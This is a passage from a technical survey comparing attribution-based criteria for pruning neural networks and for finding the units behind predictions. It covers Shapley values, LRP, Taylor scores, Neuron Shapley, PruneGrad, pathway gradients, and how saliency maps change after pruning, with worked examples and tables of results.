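- Taylor: $\bigl|\frac{1}{P}\sum_p A_{i,p}\,\partial L/\partial A_{i,p}\bigr|$, averaged over images. This is gradient times input at a hidden layer, applied to the loss. It estimates how much the loss would change if the feature map were zero, assuming that the loss is linear.
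- Shapley: the filters in a layer are the players, and the payoff is the reduction in loss. The scores add up to the loss with the whole layer removed minus the loss with the layer intact.

Shapley values require the most computation. Ancona and colleagues sampled them with $K = 5$, which took between 4 and 22 seconds per layer for 100 images on a VGG-16 network. The calculation needs only forward passes through the layers above the one being scored.

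### A network with one useless unit

Ancona and colleagues built a network with four hidden units that computes $\max(x_1, x_2)$ for inputs that are never negative:

$$y = \tfrac12\,\text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + \tfrac12\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \tfrac12\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + 0 \cdot D.$$

The first three units are A, B and C. Unit D has an outgoing weight of zero, so deleting it changes nothing. The two inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 10, and the loss is the squared error. A good criterion should give D a score of zero and give A, B and C nonzero scores, because the network needs all three. A and B should have equal scores because they play symmetrical roles. C should have the highest score because A and B are each active for only half of the inputs.

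The table shows the scores, along with the loss from removing each unit alone, a simpler criterion known as leave-one-out.

| Criterion | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero activation | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | above 0 |
| Sensitivity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Taylor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 2.1 | 2.1 | 29.2 | 0 |
| Shapley | 6.25 | 6.25 | 37.5 | 0 |

The zero-activation criterion and the weight norm both miss the useless unit because neither depends on anything after the ReLU. The weight norm can also give A and B different scores, because doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weight out of it changes the norm but not the function.

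Sensitivity and Taylor correctly give D a score of zero, but they also give the other units zero. This is because the gradient of the squared error is proportional to the error, which is zero for this network. Trained classifiers have some loss, so their Taylor scores are not all zero.

The Shapley values are computed from the average loss with different sets of units present. With no units, the output is always 0 and the loss is 50. Adding C first reduces the loss by 45.8, adding it between A and B reduces it by 37.5, and adding it last reduces it by 29.2. C's Shapley value is the average of these reductions, 37.5, and A and B share the remaining 12.5.

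Of the five criteria, only Shapley values meet all the requirements, but leave-one-out, which is not among the five, meets them too. The example therefore counts against criteria that use only weights, activations or local slopes, but it doesn't show that Shapley values are the only good alternative.

### VGG-16 without retraining

For a test on trained networks, Ancona and colleagues pruned each layer separately, one filter at a time, and measured the area under the loss curve:

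$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l}\sum_{i}\bigl[L_{l,i} - L\bigr],$$

where $L_{l,i}$ is the test loss after removing the first $i$ filters of layer $l$, $L$ is now the original test loss, and $N$ is the total number of filters and neurons. A smaller area is better. The CIFAR-10 network was a VGG-16 with 93.3% accuracy, and Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing.

| Criterion | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
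|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Weight norm | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Taylor | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Random | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Zero activation | 0.30 | 0.56 |

On CIFAR-10, only Shapley values were clearly better than random removal. One reason is that the sampling procedure deletes sets of filters and measures the loss, as the test does. This is a legitimate advantage for pruning, but sampling takes much more computation than a single backward pass.

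In the second experiment, Ancona and colleagues pruned all but the first four convolutional layers in sequence without retraining, as might be necessary when little data is available. They used one VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and another pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs in 200 classes. They computed the scores from only 100 images and removed 25% or 50% of the units in each layer for CIFAR-10, and 20% or 40% for CUB-200. Shapley values gave the best results in all four tests. Random removal came second at the lower rate on CIFAR-10 but did poorly on CUB-200, where Taylor came second.

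### Negative scores

Weight norms and the other simple criteria are never negative, but a Shapley value can be if the filter increases the loss. To test whether such units exist, Ancona and colleagues took untrained networks with two layers of 2,048 units and deleted every unit with a negative average score. The best of five networks reached 50% accuracy on MNIST and 23% on CIFAR-10, compared with about 10% before pruning.

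In trained networks, averaging signed scores can be misleading, because the same filter may help greatly on some images and do harm on others. Ancona and colleagues therefore rank filters by the mean of their scores plus twice the standard deviation. Suppose that three filters have these scores:

| Filter | Scores on individual images | Mean | Mean plus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
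| P | 0.1 on every image | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Q | 10 on half, −10 on the other half | 0 | 20 |
| R | −1 on every image | −1 | −1 |

Both rankings remove R first. The plain mean removes Q next, although half of the images depend heavily on it, whereas the adjusted score removes Q last.

The experiments on trained networks apply this rule to Shapley values but use averages for the other criteria. Taylor and sensitivity scores use absolute values for each image, so positive and negative scores can't cancel, which makes the comparison less unfair. But Ancona and colleagues adopted the rule because it produced significantly better results than simpler averaging, and the other criteria had no comparable adjustment. Some of the gap between 0.31 and 0.47 on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from the rule. Applying it to signed Taylor scores would show how much.

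### Redundant filters

A fixed ranking has trouble with filters that can replace each other. Consider a layer with three active filters, $h_1 = h_2 = h_3 = 1$, and the output

$$f = \min(h_1 + h_2,\ 1) + 0.3\,h_3.$$

The Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, while the losses from removing each filter alone are 0, 0 and 0.3. The next table shows the results of using each criterion to remove two filters.

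| Criterion | Order of removal | Output lost after one | Output lost after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, computed once | $h_3$, $h_1$ | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Leave-one-out, computed once | $h_1$, $h_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out, recomputed after each deletion | $h_1$, $h_3$ | 0 | 0.3 |

Leave-one-out fails badly if the scores aren't updated after removing $h_1$, because $h_2$ then becomes essential. Pruning by Shapley values avoids this mistake but removes the wrong filter first.

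Adamczewski, Li and van Gool (2024), in *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression*, tested how closely attribution rankings match the best sets of filters to remove. They used two layers of a small digit classifier, with 10 and 20 filters, and found the best set of each size by exhaustive search. For sets of up to five filters, they then measured the overlap between the best sets and those each ranking would remove. With 10 filters, the overlap was 0.944 for exact Shapley values and 0.916 for leave-one-out. With 20 filters, it was 0.372 for sampled Shapley values and 0.330 for leave-one-out. Even the best possible ranking reached only 0.74 in the larger layer, because the best pair to remove doesn't always include the best single filter.

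Two papers suggest ways around the problem. *Bonsai* (2026) distinguishes static scoring, which scores every layer before pruning, from progressive scoring, which scores each layer only after pruning the layers before it. Progressive scoring is slower but accounts for how earlier pruning has changed each filter's contribution. *SPRUNN* (2026) argues for criteria based on how similar filters are, which can identify near-duplicates directly. Similarity of weights is still only a proxy for redundancy, since two quite different filters can supply the same evidence.

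### LRP as a pruning criterion

*Pruning by Explaining* (Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues, 2019) proposes ranking filters by LRP. It uses the z-plus rule in every layer and sums the relevance in each feature map. The backward pass starts from a relevance of 1 instead of the class score, so every reference image counts equally regardless of the network's confidence.

For the test without retraining, they restricted ImageNet networks to three random classes. They computed the scores from ten images per class and averaged the results over 20 repetitions. At the pruning rates with the widest gaps, accuracy was 61.8 points higher with LRP than with Taylor on ResNet-18, 51.8 points higher on ResNet-50 and 9.6 points higher on VGG-16. LRP's largest leads over the weight norm were 48.3, 30.2 and 27.1 points, respectively.

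In small networks with 3,000 hidden units, LRP and the weight norm often preserved accuracy about equally well but removed different units. The first 250 units that each criterion would remove overlapped by 0.2% to 9.8%, depending on the dataset, compared with about 8.3% expected for two random selections. A network can therefore keep its accuracy after losing either of two mostly different sets of units, so good accuracy after pruning doesn't show that a criterion found the only unimportant ones.

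### Tuned LRP, integrated gradients and random removal

Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues repeated the three-class test in 2024, again with ten reference images per class and 20 random seeds. They searched for the LRP rules that gave the highest average accuracy over pruning rates from 0% to 95%. The table shows the percentage of convolutional filters that each criterion could remove while keeping 95% of the original accuracy, with a margin of error of 3 points. "Faithful LRP" is a mixture of rules that earlier researchers chose because it produced faithful heatmaps.

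| Network | Tuned LRP | Faithful LRP | Z-plus throughout | Integrated gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 26 | 23 | 21 | 7 | 6 |
| VGG-16 with batch normalization | 28 | 23 | 17 | 16 | 5 |
| ResNet-18 | 41 | 40 | 18 | 20 | 5 |
| ResNet-50 | 45 | 45 | 27 | 15 | 5 |

Tuned LRP has an advantage because the search for its settings optimized the same kind of accuracy curve that the test measures. Integrated gradients had no comparable settings to tune. The comparison also leaves out the weight norm, on the grounds that Yeom and colleagues had already shown it to be much worse.

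Tuned and faithful LRP are almost the same setting on the ResNets, so their closely matching results there don't show that tuning hardly matters. The search chose the epsilon rule for all hidden layers. As Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues describe it, the faithful setting also uses the epsilon rule there, with z-plus only in the fully connected layers, and a ResNet has just one of those. Both settings differ more from z-plus throughout, with the number of removable filters on ResNet-18 differing by more than a factor of two.

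The epsilon rule's success is surprising because in a ReLU network it gives practically the same scores as gradient times activation. The best criterion for three of the four networks therefore closely resembles Taylor, which had done poorly against LRP in 2019. The main difference is that the epsilon rule's scores are computed from the class score, while Taylor's are computed from the loss. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the correct class's score is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of that class, so an image with $p = 0.5$ counts 50 times as much as one with $p = 0.99$. A few difficult images could dominate a Taylor ranking based on only ten images per class.

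Yeom and colleagues had a different explanation. In their small networks, the 250 units that Taylor ranked highest overlapped by only about 50% between different sets of reference images, compared with over 90% for LRP. They attributed the low overlap to gradients that jump when a ReLU switches on or off. But the epsilon rule has the same jumps and still ranks filters well, so unequal weighting of the images is a more likely cause.

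### Why noisy heatmaps can rank filters well

Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues suggest two reasons why the epsilon rule's filter scores are better than its noisy pixel maps. The backward pass to a hidden layer is shorter, so less noise builds up, and summing the attributions in a feature map averages out much of the remaining noise. For a map of 14×14 positions and 30 reference images, each filter's score combines 5,880 attributions. If their errors were independent, averaging would reduce the noise by a factor of about 77. The real errors are probably correlated, but averaging reduces noise here on the same principle as blurring a saliency map.

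Rules that favour positive contributions also give cleaner heatmaps, but they distort a filter's net effect, which is what matters when someone deletes it. This distortion probably explains part of the poor result for z-plus throughout.

In the vision transformer ViT-B-16, too, the LRP setting that gave more faithful heatmaps was worse for pruning. The parts that can be pruned are attention heads, which combine information from different parts of the image, and neurons in linear layers. For the linear layers, accuracy averaged over all pruning rates was 0.87 with LRP tuned for pruning, 0.83 with the epsilon rule and 0.75 with a setting designed for faithful transformer heatmaps. For the attention heads, it was 0.85, 0.85 and 0.78, compared with 0.76 for random removal. The heatmap setting favours positive contributions because it uses the gamma rule in most linear layers and a form of z-plus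 in the attention calculation. In a separate test on about 1,000 images, its heatmaps were more faithful than those from the setting tuned for pruning. A method that works well at the pixels therefore needs a separate test at the hidden layers, and vice versa.

Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues also found it best to remove filters whose relevance is close to zero, whatever its sign. This is compatible with the case for removing harmful filters first, because relevance and Shapley values measure different things. A filter that responds to cats may have negative relevance for "corgi" and still be essential for recognizing cats, whereas a negative Shapley value for the loss means that the filter makes the network's predictions worse.

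### Ranking across layers

Ancona and colleagues remove the same share of units from each layer they prune, so they only need to compare filters within a layer. Ranking all of a network's filters together also determines how much to remove from each layer, so differences in the scale of scores between layers can distort the result. Yeom and colleagues found that the weight, gradient and Taylor criteria worked much worse unless the scores in each layer were normalized first. Without that step, pruning sometimes removed so much of one layer that the input no longer reached the output.

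LRP needs no normalization because every layer receives the same total relevance, but a joint ranking still tends to remove filters from the wide layers near the output, where that total is split among more filters. In VGG-16, the average filter gets 1/64 of the total in the first layer and 1/512 in the last. Yeom and colleagues observed this pattern for LRP and the weight norm, while Taylor and gradient scores removed more filters from the early layers. Removing a filter from an early layer saves more computation because early layers work on larger grids.

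In *SAFER*, Yvinec, Dapogny and Bailly (2023) disturbed one layer at a time in small networks to find the layers' true order of importance, then checked how often each criterion reproduced the complete order. The plain gradient and weight times gradient were among the best, at 43% on average, compared with 35% for the weights alone. No criterion exceeded 22% in any of the tests on transformers.

They also removed 20% of the neurons from a ResNet-8 trained on CIFAR-10, without retraining. One criterion determined how many neurons to remove from each layer, and another chose the neurons. The table gives the accuracy in percent for some of the 100 combinations of these criteria. IDGI is a refinement of integrated gradients.

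| Criterion for the layers | Neurons by weight | Neurons by gradient | Neurons by integrated gradients | Neurons by IDGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 31 | 63 | 75 | 73 |
| Gradient | 31 | 71 | 80 | 82 |
| Integrated gradients | 31 | 32 | 73 | 75 |

The criterion for choosing neurons mattered more than the criterion for choosing layers. Across all combinations, average accuracy ranged from 30% to 77% depending on the neuron criterion, and from 46% to 63% depending on the layer criterion. The best criterion also differed between the two tasks.

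Integrated gradients do much better in the tests by Yvinec and colleagues than in those by Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, but the two versions follow different paths. Yvinec and colleagues gradually shrink a layer's weights to zero, so their path ends with the weights removed. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues change the input image instead, so their path never passes through a network with missing filters.

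Removing whole layers is a harsher test of attribution scores than removing filters. Shukla and Tapas (2026), in *Explainability-Inspired Layer-Wise Pruning of Deep Neural Networks for Efficient Object Detection*, ranked the layers of object detectors by gradient times activation and switched off the lowest 5%. They claim a better balance of accuracy and speed than with the weight norm, but the weight norm gave better accuracy in four of their five detectors. For example, average precision on a ResNet-50 detector fell by 1.3% with the weight norm and 3.3% with attribution. The speed measurements don't support the claim either, because the method only sets weights to zero and leaves the number of operations unchanged.

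### What retraining does to the differences

Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018), in *Recovering from Random Pruning*, found that after retraining, networks that had lost 25–50% of their filters at random recovered as well as networks pruned by the best criteria of the time. They credit the recovery to the networks' plasticity. An extended version, *Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning* (2018), also compares the initial fall in accuracy and the time and data needed for recovery. Random removal was comparable to the established criteria on all of these.

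Ancona and colleagues confirmed that the gaps between criteria shrink as retraining data increases. Their low-data results show that the initial damage can still differ between criteria, at least for Shapley values, which the 2018 comparison didn't include.

Retraining doesn't always remove the differences completely. The next table shows Yeom and colleagues' results on a dataset of 15 scene types, after they removed 55% of the filters in small steps, retraining after each. Operations are in billions per image.

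| Criterion | VGG-16 accuracy (%) | VGG-16 operations | ResNet-50 accuracy (%) | ResNet-50 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 88.6 | 15.5 | 88.3 | 4.1 |
| LRP | 84.0 | 6.9 | 85.4 | 3.0 |
| Taylor | 83.0 | 4.7 | 80.3 | 2.5 |
| Gradient | 82.7 | 4.8 | 78.7 | 2.4 |
| Weight norm | 82.1 | 8.0 | 80.2 | 3.2 |

On VGG-16, LRP scores one point higher than Taylor but leaves a network that needs almost 50% more computation, so Taylor is arguably the better choice. LRP's lead on ResNet-50 is harder to dismiss, because the network pruned by weight norm needs slightly more computation and still scores five points lower.

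Published compression results are weaker evidence about pruning criteria because the methods also differ in their retraining. Adamczewski and colleagues report an error of 25.2% on ImageNet for a ResNet-50 pruned by Shapley values, with 58% of the operations removed. ResRep, one of the methods they compare it with, has an error of 23.9% with 55% removed. Both errors depend on the retraining as well as the ranking. To compare criteria, researchers need to measure performance before retraining, or retrain every pruned network the same way and compare networks that use the same number of operations.

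### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not established a best criterion. *C-SWAP* (2025) compares several attribution methods for structured pruning and finds that conductance, Internal Influence and a form of LRP perform similarly on average, though each does better on particular architectures. The paper's own method, which prunes progressively, came first on all tasks. Progressive pruning alone doesn't explain this result, because another progressive method in the comparison did badly.

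*Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (2026) distinguishes how relevant a channel is to the task from how easily other channels in its layer could replace it. The best score based on replaceability beat Taylor in 9 of 11 combinations of dataset and network, with an average gain of 0.044 in the area under the accuracy curve. Picking the best of several replaceability scores and comparing it with Taylor alone favors replaceability, so a gain this small is only modest support for it. The result does fit the problem of redundant filters, which can be relevant and still safe to remove.

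Some criteria may also differ less than they appear to. *Spectral Complex Autoencoder Pruning* (2026) cites an analysis showing that several widely used criteria can produce nearly identical rankings, and that scores are sometimes too close together to separate redundant filters from essential ones. *Loss-Aware Automatic Selection of Structured Pruning Criteria for Deep Neural Network Acceleration* (2025) states that researchers have no widely accepted rule for choosing a criterion, and proposes an algorithm that selects one from a pool for a given network.

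## Finding the few units behind a class or a single prediction

Pruning removes the filters with the lowest scores. The filters with the highest scores may show which parts of a network are responsible for recognizing a class or for its prediction for one image. One way to find these units is to remove candidates and measure how much the output degrades. Another is to keep only a few units and check that the output is preserved. The two approaches can select different units.

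### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, treat all the filters in a network as players in one game. The Shapley criterion in the previous section instead ranks each layer separately. Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, has 17,216 players. The payoff is the network's accuracy with only some of the filters working, though any other performance measure can be used. They switch a filter off by fixing its output at its average over a set of validation images, so the next layer still receives a signal of the usual size. They do not retrain the network.

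The algorithm looks only for the top filters, here the top 100:

1. Remove the filters one at a time in a random order, and credit each with the fall in accuracy.
2. Stop when accuracy drops below a threshold, and give the remaining filters zero credit for that ordering.
3. Update each filter's average credit and its confidence interval.
4. In later orderings, measure only the filters whose intervals contain the 100th-highest score, since these may or may not belong in the top 100. Finish when there are none left.

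Step 4 is a multi-armed bandit method, which concentrates sampling on the options that are still in doubt. Ghorbani and Zou tested it on a SqueezeNet with 2,976 filters that they trained to classify faces by gender. Ordinary sampling needed about 100,000 samples per filter, while the bandit method needed fewer than 10,000 for most filters. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.988. Stopping early cut the computation by roughly another factor of ten, but scoring the filters of Inception-v3 still took 21 hours on 100 machines.

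Removing the ten highest-scoring filters from Inception-v3 cut its accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing 20 cut it to 8%, and removing 30 cut it to chance. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. When filters were ranked by conductance, the integrated-gradients score for hidden units, it took about twice as many removals to cause the same drop.

To find filters for a single class, Ghorbani and Zou set the payoff to the share of that class's images that the network recognizes, and excluded the filters that mattered most for overall accuracy. Removing the top 20 filters for "carousel" reduced accuracy on that class to 8%, compared with 40% when the filters were chosen by conductance. In each of the four classes they present, removing 40 filters severely damaged recognition of the class but left overall accuracy intact. These class-specific filters were more common in deeper layers, while the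 filters that mattered for all classes tended to be in early ones.

Filters in the SqueezeNet were scored by their contribution to accuracy on a demographically balanced set of faces. Removing the filters with the most negative scores raised accuracy for Black women from 54.7% to 81.9%.

These experiments show that a few filters are necessary, but not that they are sufficient. Removing a random 10% of Inception-v3's filters also makes the network fail, so the top 30 would not be enough on their own.

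This fragility also affects the scores. A filter gets credit almost only in orderings where it is among the first tenth removed, because after that the network has no accuracy left to lose. If two filters can replace each other, removing them lowers accuracy only when both are in that first tenth, which happens in about 1% of orderings. Each then gets roughly a twentieth of the credit of an equally useful filter that has no substitute. A filter may therefore score low because another filter can replace it.

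### PruneGrad

*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh et al., 2019) introduced PruneGrad, a method for explaining individual predictions. It prunes the network separately for each image and uses the gradient of the remaining network as the saliency map. It removes single activations, each at one position in a feature map, instead of whole filters.

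Let $M$ be a mask of zeros and ones that marks which units to keep, and $f_p(x, M)$ the output of the pruned network. The aim is to change the output as little as possible while keeping at most $\kappa$ units:

$$\min_M \bigl|f_p(x, M) - f(x)\bigr| \quad \text{with} \quad \|M\|_0 \le \kappa.$$

There are too many masks to try them all, so PruneGrad scores each unit separately. It applies the Taylor criterion from the previous section to single activations, using the output instead of the loss. One backward pass gives all the scores. PruneGrad then removes the units with the lowest scores, and a second backward pass through the pruned network gives the map.

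For ResNet-50, Khakzar and colleagues removed 70% of the units, which changed the output by 15% on average. Removing roughly half of the network's units would not change the output at all. Those units pass no gradient back to the pixels, so removing them doesn't change the attribution map either. The difference between PruneGrad and the plain gradient must come from removing the other 20% of the network's units, which is about two-fifths of the units that had any effect.

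On ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test, PruneGrad did much better than the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. This held for a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 and for a ResNet-50 on Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs in 500 classes. PruneGrad did not beat Grad-CAM, but a variant of PruneGrad that computes the map at a late hidden layer did. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that PruneGrad's grainy maps leave visible parts of the bird that the retrained network can learn from, while a smooth map covers the whole bird. If so, a map's ROAR score depends partly on its smoothness. Heavier pruning improved the ROAR results up to a point, but removing 95% of the units made them worse again.

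In the parameter-randomization test on ResNet-50, PruneGrad's maps changed about as much as the plain gradient's, which were the most sensitive of all.

### The same output from different units

In 2021 the same six researchers showed in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) that the wrong units can satisfy PruneGrad's stated aim. Removing an active unit can switch on a unit that was inactive for the original image, and that unit may then supply the output.

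A network with four hidden units is enough to show this. For one image, the first layer has activations $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 1$. The second layer and the output are

$$c = \text{ReLU}(h_1), \qquad d = \text{ReLU}(2h_2 - 2h_1), \qquad y = c + d.$$

In the full network, $d$ is inactive because $2 - 4$ is negative, and the whole output comes from $h_1$ by way of $c$. Removing $h_1$ also removes the inhibition that kept $d$ off.

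| Units kept | $c$ | $d$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| $h_1$ and $c$ | 2 | removed | 2 |
| $h_2$ and $d$ | removed | 2 | 2 |

Either pair alone can reproduce the output, but only $h_1$ and $c$ caused it, in the sense that the signal that produced the original output passed through them. The choice of pair also changes the explanation. With $h_1$ and $c$, the output's slope is 1 with respect to $h_1$ and 0 with respect to $h_2$. With $h_2$ and $d$, the slopes are 0 and 2. If $h_1$ responds to a bird's beak and $h_2$ to the branch the bird sits on, the second explanation marks the branch, which had no effect on the original output.

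To see whether this can happen in a trained network, Khakzar and colleagues wrote a deliberately bad pruning algorithm. It repeatedly removes the active unit with the lowest score and never removes an inactive one. They applied it to VGG-16 on 1,000 ImageNet images, stopping when 10% of the units remained. About 69% of the remaining units had been inactive in the original network.

An algorithm designed to fail shows only that such solutions exist. Distillation-guided routing, a 2018 method that learns a gate for each unit, provides better evidence of a practical problem. Even when all the gates started fully open, about 8% of the units it selected had originally been inactive. With random starting values, its selections differed much more from the originally active units.

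### Choosing units by contribution

The remedy is to score every unit in the intact network and keep the ones with the highest scores. Khakzar and colleagues use two scores, PruneGrad's, which estimates a unit's marginal contribution (also called leave-one-out), and integrated gradients with zero activations as the baseline. Both give inactive units a score of zero, so a path made up of units with positive scores can't include any inactive units.

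PruneGrad avoids the flaw in its objective because it computes its scores once, before removing any units, and so removes the inactive units first.

In the example, the two scores select the right pair, but other measures of contribution would not.

| Unit | Gradient times activation | Integrated gradients | Output lost on removal | Shapley value within the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
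| $h_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $c$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $d$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exact marginal contribution of $h_1$ is zero because $d$ takes over when $h_1$ is removed. The gradient does not account for this backup, so it is a poor estimate of the effect of removal but a good guide to where the signal went. A unit can therefore cause an output without being necessary for it. Conversely, *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) notes that in language models with redundant circuits, a component may affect the behaviour only after the primary circuit is removed.

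However, a path selected with a zero baseline always leaves out units that affect the output by being inactive, like $h$ in the earlier network $f = 1 - h$.

### The pathway gradient

After selecting a path, Khakzar and colleagues freeze all the remaining units at their original activations instead of setting them to zero. The output and all the activations stay the same for the original image, but gradients flow only through the selected units. The pathway gradient is the gradient of this frozen network's output with respect to the pixels.

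For a network with two hidden layers and weight matrices $W_1$, $W_2$ and $W_3$, the plain gradient and the pathway gradient are

$$W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_3 E_2 W_2 E_1 W_1.$$

The diagonal matrices $D_1$ and $D_2$ have a 1 for each active unit, while $E_1$ and $E_2$ have a 1 only for the selected units. The plain gradient sums the effects of all active routes from a pixel to the output, and the pathway gradient includes only the routes on which every unit made a large contribution.

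Khakzar and colleagues also prove that the frozen network is locally linear, meaning that its gradient is constant in some region around the image. A ReLU network changes slope only where a unit switches on or off. If $z_i$ is a selected unit's value before the ReLU, the image lies at a distance of $|z_i| / \|\nabla_x z_i\|$ from that unit's switching point, as long as no other unit switches first. The radius of the linear region is the smallest of these distances:

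$$r = \min_i \frac{|z_i|}{\|\nabla_x z_i\|}.$$

Every selected unit is active, so every $z_i$ is positive, and therefore $r$ is too. The frozen units can't switch. This guarantee is limited because $r$ may be tiny, and an ordinary ReLU network is also locally linear around almost every image. The proof doesn't show that the pathway gradient is stable over a useful distance.

The evidence for the method is therefore mainly experimental. The table gives the area under the curve for ROAR and for a test that deletes the least important pixels first and records the change in output. A smaller area is better on both tests.

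| Method | ROAR, CIFAR-10 | ROAR, Birdsnap | Least important first, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.728 | 0.269 | 0.046 |
| Integrated gradients at the pixels | 0.741 | 0.242 | 0.041 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.584 | 0.096 | 0.009 |
| Pathway gradient, marginal contribution | 0.580 | 0.117 | 0.010 |
| Pathway gradient, integrated gradients | 0.574 | 0.099 | 0.010 |
| The same, smoothed | 0.524 | 0.090 | 0.009 |

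Selecting hidden units by integrated gradients works far better than applying integrated gradients to the pixels. Khakzar and colleagues suggest this is because a hidden unit responds to a group of related pixels, while removing a single pixel from an object has little effect. But the unsmoothed pathway gradient performs only about as well as Grad-CAM, so its advantage over Grad-CAM is finer detail. The pathway gradient also passed the parameter-randomization test.

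These tests score the final map and don't directly check whether the selected units caused the output. Khakzar and colleagues got more direct evidence by generating images that maximize the output of a network restricted to the selected units. For a photograph of figs, paths chosen by contribution produced images of figs with only 2% of the units. Most of the paths chosen to preserve the output produced images closer to noise.

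### Later work on paths and circuits

Later papers search for important units in other types of networks and for other purposes. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) traces a sequence of influential neurons through the layers of a transformer and uses it to guide pruning. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the sampling methods from Neuron Shapley to find important neurons in networks that learn one task after another.

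In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) compute integrated gradients for the channels of a ResNet-50 on 50,000 images and use an autoencoder to find groups of channels that contribute together. They then take the group most closely tied to a class and remove its top channels to test necessity, or keep only those channels to test sufficiency. Groups based on contributions identified necessary and sufficient channels more reliably than groups based on activations.

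High accuracy in a sufficiency test can be misleading. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) look for the channels in a ResNet-101 that suffice to recognize one class. They repeat the search on 1,000 random subsets of the class's images and keep only the channels selected consistently, which guarantees that adding, removing or replacing one image won't change the selection. The resulting circuits used about a third of the channels and reached 95% accuracy, compared with 78% for the full network. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, the circuits reached 94% and the full network 7%.

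A circuit that is right where the full network is wrong does not reproduce the full network's computation. The test also uses only images of the circuit's own class, so a crocodile circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100%. The stability guarantee is useful, but the accuracy figures don't show that these channels caused the original predictions.

Scoring whole units can also hide effects that cancel. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, divide a network's output among the individual routes from input to output. A hidden unit's conductance is the sum of the contributions from all routes through it. In a small digit classifier, they found a unit that was highly active for images of a 3 but contributed little to the score for "3", because strong positive and negative contributions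 nearly cancelled. A method that ranks units by net contribution could miss this unit.

There may also be no single correct set of units. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each and found many different circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different circuits with the same function in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

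Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 selected neurons in small language models. Replacing the activations of all 12 changed the answer to 28 two-step questions. For 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the answer.

In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right answer by 27%, but setting them to their average values from other questions had almost no effect. Their activations were nearly constant, so the model depended on them but apparently got no information about the question from them. In an image classifier, contribution scores with a zero baseline could likewise give a high score to a unit that is equally active for every image. Neuron Shapley avoids this problem by replacing a unit's activation with its average.

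## Explanations after pruning without retraining

Researchers can use attributions to choose what to prune from a network, and pruning can then change the attributions. Without retraining, any change in the network's saliency maps comes from either the pruning or randomness in the attribution method. Researchers disagree about whether the maps change before the network's predictions do.

### Stable labels and unstable maps

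In *Evaluating Explanation Robustness to Model Pruning*, Tan (2024) reported that removing the least important weights can corrupt explanations while hardly affecting predictions. Tan's dissertation, *Evaluable Explainability and Applications to 3D Vision* (2025), gives the details. Tan pruned a small convolutional network for MNIST, with 147,146 parameters and 98.59% accuracy, and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, with 93.2% accuracy. Each round removed 10% of the parameters, up to 50% for the small network and 40% for the ResNet-18.

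One pruning criterion, Optimal Brain Damage, scores a weight $w_i$ by $h_{ii}w_i^2/2$, where $h_{ii}$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. In a fully trained network, this score estimates how much the loss would rise if the weight were removed. The other criterion squares a Taylor estimate of the change in loss.

After losing half of its parameters, the small network gave 98.88% of the test images the same label as before. But for most attribution methods, only about half of the pixels with the top 10% of attributions stayed in the top 10%. The table shows how much of each network Optimal Brain Damage had removed when the agreement between the attribution maps from before and after pruning fell below 0.8.

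| Method | Small network, rank correlation | Small network, shared top pixels | ResNet-18, rank correlation | ResNet-18, shared top pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 40% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Integrated gradients | 40% | 30% | Not by 40% | 40% |
| Grad-CAM | 30% | 20% | Not by 40% | 30% |
| LRP | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| LIME | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| KernelSHAP | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

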